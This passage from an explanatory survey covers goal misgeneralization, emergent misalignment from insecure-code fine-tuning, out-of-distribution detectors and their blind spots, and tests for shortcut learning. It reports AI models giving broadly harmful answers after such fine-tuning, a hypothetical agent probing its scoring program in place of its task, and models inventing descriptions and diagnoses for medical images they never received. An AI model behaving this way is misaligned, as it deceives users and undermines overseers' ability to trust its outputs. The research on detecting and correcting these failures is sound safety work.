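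The other two results are less impressive. In the medical experiment, ordinary training produced at most about 22 misaligned answers out of 800 and GRASP about 4, so there was little misalignment to remove. In the financial experiment, GRASP led to a higher score for substance than ordinary training did, but both scores were below the 1.69 the model had received before fine-tuning.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets for which their assumptions seemed plausible, but a developer with new data couldn't be sure that the strongest direction was the unwanted one. If the task itself pushed most consistently in one direction, GRASP would remove part of the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether to remove it, so a person still has to decide which correlations are spurious.

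The 0.0% misalignment rate for insecure code was measured on general questions that don't mention programming. In the experiments with bad advice, unrelated good answers also reduced misalignment on such questions to a few percent, but a cue brought it back. Testing GRASP with coding cues would show whether it prevents misalignment from returning.

### Selecting between policies

In the persona formula, a model is a weighted mixture of characters. Training could change the model's behaviour by changing these weights, without teaching the characters anything new. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to show how this can cause generalization failures, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

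The researchers labelled a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, putting either A or B in front of each. They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob refuses A and answers B. Each character begins by giving their name, so the researchers could see which one the model had adopted. After this stage of training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

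Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on questions labelled A only. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions behind the two labels were identical, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained it on B instead, it became Bob and refused the questions labelled A.

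A small calculation shows why. Let $w_i$ be the weight of character $i$ in the mixture and $r_i$ its average reward in training. If the characters themselves stay fixed and each weight comes from an adjustable score $\eta_i$ by the usual softmax formula, then training changes the score at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob always refuses them. With equal weights, $\bar{r}$ is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Alice has almost all the weight. What Alice does with B questions has no effect on the calculation, because training never includes any.

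Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every character that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if two characters earn the same top reward but one starts with more weight, its lead over the other keeps growing. If one were the policy the designers intended and the other a proxy that works equally well in training, reinforcement learning in this idealised model would favour whichever started with more weight.

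Another of their experiments used years as labels. Each of three characters answered questions up to a cutoff year, 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused questions from later years. After the first stage, the model followed the 2024 cutoff 78% of the time. After training on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026, it followed the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Each round fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0%. The researchers built this failure in, since none of the characters answered questions from 2027. The experiment still shows how a developer who regularly retrained a model on recent data could see steady improvement and have the same problem the next year.

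In these models, unlike natural ones, the researchers chose both the characters and the labels. The core result also held for three other language models, and for two sets of questions that had real differences instead of labels. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that this kind of failure can happen, but they don't expect natural failures to look much like the ones in their models.

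### Inner misalignment or an inferred persona

The restaurant-review models fit the broad definition of inner misalignment. They were trained on correct scores but stopped following the rule behind those scores when ambiance no longer accompanied a good review. It is unknown whether they fit the narrow definition, because the experiments didn't test for an internal search. The same is true of the models trained on insecure code and bad advice. GRASP finds a direction in their weights, which is neither a search nor an explicit objective.

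Emergent misalignment is harder to classify, even under the broad definition. Few developers would want insecure code in a product, so training on it already involves outer misalignment. The broad misbehaviour has to be classified separately. One of Ngo's tests for telling inner from outer misalignment is to score the new behaviour with the original training objective. That objective compares the model's words with an example answer, and the coding data contain no example answer to a question about marriage, so the test gives no result.

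Conditional misalignment looks more clearly like an inner failure. ContextLift added situations in which "follow the request" and "follow the topic" call for different answers, without correcting any of the bad answers. Blue doors would have done much the same for the agent that learned to seek red things. But goal misgeneralization also requires the model to remain competent. An incoherent answer doesn't meet that condition, and an answer that responds to the wrong sentence may not either.

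There is even less evidence about the cause of a failure found by accident. Suppose an agent in a test stops working on its task and tries to find out how the scoring program works. It may have learned a proxy because information about the scorer happened to accompany success in training, or flawed training rewards may have reinforced studying the scorer. As with sycophancy, an investigator couldn't tell which from the behaviour alone and would have to examine the training rewards.

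Alternatively, these models may infer what sort of author would write the training examples and then write as that author would, rather than learn a shortcut from an accidental cue. Hidden security flaws are good evidence of bad intentions, and someone who sabotages code might well give harmful advice about other things. If so, the link between the code and the broader misbehaviour also exists outside the training set, and "spurious" may be the wrong word for it.

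Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the persona explanation but still call the correlation spurious. They argue that nothing in pretraining implies that all of a model's code should come from someone who hides malicious behaviour, and that the link exists only because of how people made the fine-tuning data. This is right about code in general, since programmers write most security flaws by mistake, but it is less convincing about flaws that an author has deliberately hidden. Either way, a developer who wanted the model to learn only the coding task would not want the persona.

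The control experiment favours the persona explanation. It used the same code but gave an innocent reason for writing it, a request for teaching material, and the broad misalignment disappeared. A shortcut explanation could still account for this if the model learned to associate that request with harmless intentions.

The ContextLift results don't settle the question. The added examples show an ordinary, helpful assistant answering after a user has mentioned a security problem. They would weaken a shortcut from the topic to bad answers, but would also make the malicious persona less likely in that context. Mai and Kaczér combine the two explanations by treating the context as the shortcut feature that triggers a persona.

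The explanations suggest different fixes. If the model has learned a shortcut, developers need examples that separate the context from the bad answers, as ContextLift's copies do. If the model is drawing a reasonable conclusion about the author, developers could instead change what the examples imply about the author, as the teaching material did without altering the code.

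## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

ContextLift, GRASP and regret-based training all change how a model learns. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a detector for inputs that look unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. When the detector flags an input, the system can stop, decline to answer or hand over to a person. Jan Leike's plan of retraining a model on new situations depends on such a detector.

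A proxy goal usually diverges from the intended goal in situations that training didn't cover. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could therefore catch the failure even if nobody knew which proxy the model had learned. But most of these detectors rely on measurements of the trained model itself, so they may miss a change in something the model never learned to represent.

### Confidence and Mahalanobis distance

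A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Most classifiers end with a softmax step, which turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes. The detector flags any input whose highest probability is low. These probabilities only compare the known classes with each other. An input that resembles none of the classes can still get a high probability if it lies well to one side of the boundary between two of them (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

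Distance-based detectors avoid this by checking how close an input is to the training examples. They usually take the features from the layer just before the output, which form a list of numbers $z$ for each input. From the training data, the developer computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$. The developer also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all the classes, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how each pair of features varies together. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class $c$ is

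$$D_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu_c)}$$

The detector's score is the smallest of these distances, so an input only has to be close to one class to pass. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

Suppose the network of an agent playing CoinRun has two features, "coin here" and "wall here". In training, where the coin was always beside the end wall, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With a single class whose mean is zero, the squared distance of a point $(a, b)$ is

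$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{0.19}$$

The coin and wall appear together at the point (1, 1), and the coin appears without the wall at (1, −1). Both points are 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{0.2/0.19} = 1.03$ and $\sqrt{3.8/0.19} = 4.47$. If the features follow a normal distribution, 59% of training inputs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, but only about 1 in 22,000 has a larger one than the second. A threshold of 2.45 would pass 95% of training inputs and flag the coin without a wall. Neither feature has an unusual value on its own, so the detector is responding to the break in their usual correlation.

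A stronger correlation makes the break easier to detect. At 0.99, the second point would have a distance of 14.1. But the more reliably the coin and the wall go together, the less learning both improves a network's predictions, and networks trained on several equally predictive features have relied on only the simplest. If this network learned only "wall here", the two points would become 1 and −1, which are equally far from the mean, so the detector would pass both. No other formula applied to that one feature could reveal where the coin is.

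Other features can also hide the signal. Suppose the network has 1,000 more features unrelated to coins or walls. On familiar inputs, they add about 1,000 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. The broken correlation makes the coin and wall features add only 18 more than usual, so a detector would rarely flag it.

Gabriel Melo applied Mahalanobis distance to inner misalignment in a 2024 project for BlueDot's AI Alignment course. Melo attributed the gap between learned and intended behaviour to spurious correlations, and tried to detect this gap by modelling the correlations among a network's features. The version that treated each class separately was good at detecting adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. Results on out-of-distribution data were mixed. The project is very weak evidence that the method works, because it lasted four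 weeks, its summary gives no figures, and neither task tests whether a model has learned the wrong rule or goal.

### How well distance works on images

Researchers test detectors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, usually with two measures. The AUROC, which the X-ray studies also used, is here the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) counts familiar inputs as the positives. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when researchers set its threshold to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better.

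*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 image models. The familiar pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar ones from five other collections. The average FPR@95 (lower is better) was 52.7% for softmax confidence, 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the paper's improved version.

The ordinary distance had worked well for some models and badly for others, even when they classified images about equally well. On one collection, it missed 58.2% of unfamiliar pictures with one model and 31.3% with another. Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In many networks, the lengths vary far more than this assumption allows. Inputs with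 short feature vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not, and even plain black images often passed as familiar.

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This lowered the average miss rate for 41 of the 44 models and reduced the 58.2% to 31.3%.

Even so, a system using the improved detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar. At the average rate, it would flag about 65 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

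*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, ICML 2026) investigates why the detector's results differ so much between models. The paper reports that two properties of the training features together track how well the detector works: the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread out, and how quickly the variation within a class falls off from its widest direction to its narrowest.

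They used these properties to adjust each model's features, replacing $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives them all the same length. The method sets $\beta$ using only the training data. Across 12 models, the average FPR@95 was 37.2% with unchanged features, 36.0% with equal lengths and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Equal lengths helped much less here than in the earlier study, which covered a wider range of network designs. Models still differed widely after the adjustment, with miss rates from 25.3% to 45.5%. A developer can't use classification accuracy to predict which models will do well, because models whose accuracy differed by more than ten points often detected unfamiliar pictures equally well.

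### Whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to measure

A network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on others that look familiar. A network that recognises digits by their shape can read a blue 7 even if every digit in its training data was red or green. But if a network detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, an X-ray of an untreated patient may closely resemble the training data, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs won't flag it when the network misses the disease.

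Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers don't measure unfamiliarity. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. An input from a new source may have features close to those seen in training and still get a confident label.

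In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. As in the missing-coin problem, the training task didn't require the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals largely overlapped.

Confidence scores could be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them, although they are familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures were unfamiliar but got the same confidence as familiar images. Across 14 models, the average FPR@95 of confidence-based scores was over 60%.

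To see how much of the error a better formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures by their features, using examples of both. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. With the largest network tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on the hardest collection was still below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might have reduced it somewhat.

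They also found that irrelevant features cause much of the remaining error. Keeping only the features most useful for a particular set of unfamiliar pictures improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

The usual fixes have similar limits. Developers can give a classifier an extra class for "anything else", but they have to find examples to put in it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure, another fix, trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of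 the collections they tried, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the model should have handled. Developers can also base detection on uncertainty about the model's parameters, which they often estimate from disagreement between several models. This method got worse as the training data grew, because more data reduces this uncertainty.

One reply is that faulty tests cause some of the apparent failure. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included a class from the network's training data among its supposedly unfamiliar inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Müller and Hein note that most of the collections they used contain some familiar pictures, and their method improved results even more on one that earlier researchers had cleaned. But *Decodable but Not Detectable* presents its finding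 as adding to the critique, not refuting it, and a faulty benchmark doesn't explain why the network failed to detect dogs.

A stronger reply is that modern networks are rarely trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because a network that has learned to recognise dogs can use those features later. Pretraining helps only if the system keeps the features it needs. An agent that learns to play a game from scratch, as the CoinRun agents did, has no pretrained features to use.

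Janiak and colleagues argue that an imperfect detector is still useful as one safeguard among several, but warn against basing deployment decisions on OOD scores alone. This seems right for ordinary image classifiers, where the detector catches many unfamiliar inputs with little overhead. The argument is weaker for proxy goals, because a learned shortcut affects which unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

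### Inputs that contain the shortcut

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, where the shortcut feature is the background. They trained networks on versions where the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They measured how often a confidence-type score failed to flag three kinds of unfamiliar picture: landscapes with no birds, scenes from a general collection, and house numbers.

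| Background matches bird | Landscapes missed | General scenes missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 43.9% |

Landscapes were the hardest to detect because they contain the shortcut feature. Networks classified 93.9% of unfamiliar pictures with water as water birds, and 80.7% of those with land as land birds. Networks trained on stronger correlations also missed more of the other pictures, which contain neither birds nor the training backgrounds.

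The correlation doesn't explain all of this, because the score missed 59.9% of the landscapes even when the background carried no information about the bird. The figures are averages of only four runs, and the landscape results varied by about 12 points between runs. The increase from 59.9% to 74.4% is therefore less certain than the gap between landscapes and other pictures.

The gap was wider with Mahalanobis distance. When backgrounds matched 70% of the time, it missed 69.35% of the landscapes but only 0.8% of the other unfamiliar pictures. A developer who tested it only on house numbers and general scenes would conclude that it detects almost all unfamiliar pictures.

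Zohrabi and colleagues designed a detector for this situation. It first averages the feature vectors of each class to get a prototype, then classifies each training example by its nearest prototype. Suppose most water birds in the training data appear over water. The water-bird prototype will then include many features of water, and water birds photographed on land may be closer to the land-bird prototype. The method puts these misclassified examples in a separate group with its own prototype. It then reassigns every example to the nearest prototype within its class and recalculates the averages. A new picture's score is its distance to the nearest prototype in any class.

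Averaged over several datasets with spurious correlations, this method improved the AUROC by 4.7% and the FPR@95 by 9.3% compared with the second-best method. It doesn't need background labels, but it does need some training examples in which the shortcut fails, because these supply the misclassified groups. If every water bird in the training data appeared over water, the method would have no exceptions to learn from.

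The standard measures can also penalise a useful alarm. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a network biased by the background may have low confidence when classifying a picture of a water bird on land. If the detector flags that picture, a benchmark counts it as a false alarm because water birds are a known class, but a developer looking for shortcuts would want it flagged.

### Confident wrong answers from language models

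A question about someone who never appeared in a language model's training data is an unfamiliar input, but it may contain a familiar surname. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied how familiar surnames affect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random.

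They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and tested several ways of detecting hallucinations. Some methods measured how uncertain the model was about its words. Another method used a linear probe to detect signs of falsehood in the model's internal state. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but all the methods became much less reliable as $\rho$ approached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters about the invented people.

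If $\rho$ is 0.9, a model that guesses a stranger's birth city from the surname will be right at least 90% of the time, so high confidence is justified. But it will be just as confident about strangers with the same surname for whom the guess is wrong. A detector that looks only at confidence can't separate the wrong guesses from the right ones, however well calibrated the model is.

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about people it hasn't learned about. As the correlation grew stronger, the models refused less often when asked about unfamiliar people and recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

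Their theoretical analysis suggests that this is a side effect of generalizing. In a simplified setting, they prove that certain learning methods will pick up such correlations if the methods generalize well. A method that only memorized its training examples would make unknown cases trivial to detect, but it would be almost useless on anything new.

To see whether larger models have the same problem, the researchers asked GPT-5 and three openly available models factual questions. They couldn't control the correlations in those models' training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how closely the subject of each question was associated with the model's answer. They based the estimate on how often the two appeared in the same articles, relative to how often each appeared overall. When the association was stronger, the models tended to be more confident and to give more consistent answers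 over ten attempts. On the two models for which the researchers could test the full set of detectors, most detectors did little better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations.

This part of the study is less conclusive. Two names can appear together because of a true and relevant connection, so co-occurrence is only a rough measure of spurious correlation. Questions with strong associations may also be harder to check for other reasons. The experiments on invented people are better evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the correlation and kept everything else the same.

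### Agents that ask a mentor

Detecting an unfamiliar input is more useful to an agent if someone can help when it happens. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the second acted as its mentor and chose the next move.

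They first tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next move. With all five, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Standing at the wall was probably unfamiliar, since in training the coin was there and touching it ended the level. The agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the real difference from training.

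Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs into a small region and flags anything that lands outside it. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features and led the agent to ask for help throughout the level, but the requests were unrelated to the appearance of the coin.

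An agent that asked for help at random did as well as the best of these detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin. Any method that asks a competent mentor for help often enough will improve the score, so the uncertainty measures' improvement over no help is little evidence that they detected anything.

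To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real developer couldn't do. Each controller decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor would move. The one that received the screen image gave control to the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal features did so 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often were.

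Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that uses only that state has no information about the coin, like the network that represents "wall here" but not "coin here". The evidence is indirect, since the second controller might have ignored a weak signal about the coin because ledges were a good enough guide. Langosco and colleagues had also found that the coin may slightly influence such an agent. But even if the state contained some trace of the coin, none of the detectors based on that state used it.

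A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested whether these results were peculiar to CoinRun. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. The environments generally became harder or changed in appearance after training, so the study is about asking for help in general rather than wrong goals specifically.

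An agent in these tests couldn't practise with its expert beforehand, which made it hard to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues simulated working with the expert on the training tasks by having an undertrained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help. They then chose the threshold that worked best in this simulation. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used the simulation.

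No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with the frequency set by rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on the agent's uncertainty did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Among controllers trained with full access to the test conditions, those that received the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Like the CoinRun result, this suggests that an agent trained only to do a task may not keep the information that would reveal when it needs help.

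Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent with a mentor can learn to do well even when some mistakes are permanent. Over time, the agent asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of its steps. It learns efficiently by applying what the mentor taught it in one state to similar states. But if an agent's features left out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle could look just like one it had already mastered, and it would then have no reason to ask.

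## Testing which feature or goal a model follows

To find out which rule a model has learned, a developer has to list the rules it might have learned, work out what each one predicts, and look for situations where the predictions differ. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't show which of these rules the model follows.

### What a test can tell apart

Suppose a developer has two hypotheses about an agent that plays CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "run right", and considers them equally likely. Each result $x_i$ changes the odds by a factor equal to its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

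$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{coin}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{coin})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{right})}{P(x_i\mid\text{coin})}$$

In an ordinary level, with the coin at the far right, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the factor is 1 and the odds are still even after 10,000 such levels.

Now the developer moves the coin. Suppose an agent that runs right misses the coin with probability 0.9, and an agent that wants the coin misses it with probability 0.1. Each miss multiplies the odds that the agent's goal is to run right by 9, so two misses move those odds from even to 81:1. This assumes the results are independent once we know the agent's goal. If the same kind of monster guarded the coin both times, the second miss would be weaker evidence.

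If coins are placed at random, 0.9 is too high an estimate of how often an agent that just moves right will miss them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. It ran into the coin in 55.50% of the levels with moved coins, so it missed in 44.50%. If an agent that pursues the coin misses it 10% of the time, a miss multiplies by only 4.45 the odds that an agent is just moving right. A developer would learn more from levels where the coin is out of a right-moving agent's path.

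The other probability also needs checking, because even an agent with the intended goal fails some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that some of their test levels were unsolvable. They trained some agents only on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and used those agents' results as the highest score to expect.

The calculation compares only the hypotheses on the list. "Go to the end wall" predicts the same misses as "run right". If the developer had included it from the start, with equal odds for all three hypotheses, two misses would have left the odds at 81:81:1, and "run right" would have a probability of just under 50%. Researchers separated those two hypotheses with another test, in which they made the wall permeable. A proxy that nobody has listed gets no probability, and the calculation doesn't show that it is missing.

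### Accuracy in the worst group

The simplest test for a classifier is to measure its accuracy only on examples where the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the water birds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the land birds over land.

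| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A network trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average, with the test groups weighted by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average could hardly have shown the problem, because a network that misclassified every water bird on land and nothing else would still have scored 98.8%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set, which gave them enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy in each group.

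They also tried their own method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. This works badly when a network can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. It worked much better when they stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, by penalizing large weights or ending training early.

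| How training was limited | Ordinary training: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |

With early stopping, the two methods differ by less than a point on average accuracy and by 79 points in the worst group.

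Whoever defines the groups for group DRO has to suspect roughly the right shortcut. In a dataset of celebrity faces where hair colour correlated with sex, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in the group definitions with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. With the resulting 64 groups, group DRO scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

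Worst-group accuracy is an average over the examples that happen to be in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. A good score for water birds on land may therefore depend on which water birds the test contains.

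### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test compares two versions of the same input that differ in one feature, whereas a comparison between groups uses different birds. For example, a developer can paste the same duck onto a photo of a lake and then onto a photo of a forest. If the network's answer changes, the background caused the change. DeGrave and colleagues did this with X-rays by swapping the left and right markers.

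Such tests can mislead in two ways. First, an edit may leave traces, such as a sharp outline around the pasted duck, and the network may respond to those. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by also swapping random patches of the same size. Second, a model may respond to either of two features. Suppose a skin-cancer model calls a lesion malignant if the photograph shows a ruler or a doctor's ink mark. If a photograph contains both, removing only one doesn't change the result, so a developer who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Testing combinations solves this, but ten suspected features have 1,024 combinations.

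### Taking the evidence away

A developer can also withhold the information the answer should depend on, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Hans. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that answer questions about images. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without the images. The study covered 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* (2026).

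On average, the models described details of the missing images, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions testers commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and sometimes the model gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease much more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might report cancer instead of asking for the photograph.

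Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would still keep about 71% of its accuracy.

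The effect is smaller after correcting for random guessing, but still not small. On a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% of the questions right with images and 43.8% without. Random guessing would give 20%, so the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing when it had no images.

GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the testers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they withheld the image without saying so. On a benchmark of academic subjects, saying nothing gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and lower accuracy in 5. Benchmark designers have often looked for questions that a model can answer from the text alone by explicitly asking it to guess, so they have probably missed some.

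To test how much the text could reveal, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the larger models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions came from the same benchmark, so they probably contained the same cues as the training questions. Unlike the radiologists, the model had also trained on half a million similar questions.

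The small model also wrote explanations, some of which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the benchmark's own. A model's description of an image is therefore poor evidence that it used the image.

None of this proves that the models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that. A model that can answer from the text alone might still use the image. A tester could check by keeping the question and substituting an image that calls for a different answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have given the image too little weight.

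Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On the microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is lower than random guessing. The method deletes questions whose wording suggests the right answer and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong one, along with questions that are hard for other reasons. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from the text. Asadi and colleagues recommend the shortened benchmarks only for comparing the models used to make them.

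### Auditing the data before training

All these tests need a trained model, but an audit of the dataset can look for shortcuts that a model might learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a method for medical images that scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the camera used, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a network could recover the attribute from the image.

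In the invented skin dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a ruler appeared in 95% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones. Before looking for a ruler, one bit of information is missing about each label. Knowing whether there is a ruler supplies

$$1-\big[-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\big]=0.71 \text{ bits}$$

A ruler is also easy to see, so it scores high on both measures and is a likely shortcut. The patient's file number might have equally high utility if the cancer clinic numbered its patients separately, but a network can't learn to use a number it can't detect in the image. To check the scores, the researchers inserted artefacts into images and trained hundreds of models. The method reliably identified the artefacts that biased those models, including nearly imperceptible ones.

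Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration extended the method to other kinds of data, including text, and published the new version, G-AUDIT, in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) reports that the riskiest attributes G-AUDIT found in a set of medical images were the height and width of the image and the year of collection. It also reports that in health records used to study stigmatizing language by physicians, the riskiest attribute was the clinical specialty, which for several tasks ranked above the patient's sex or race.

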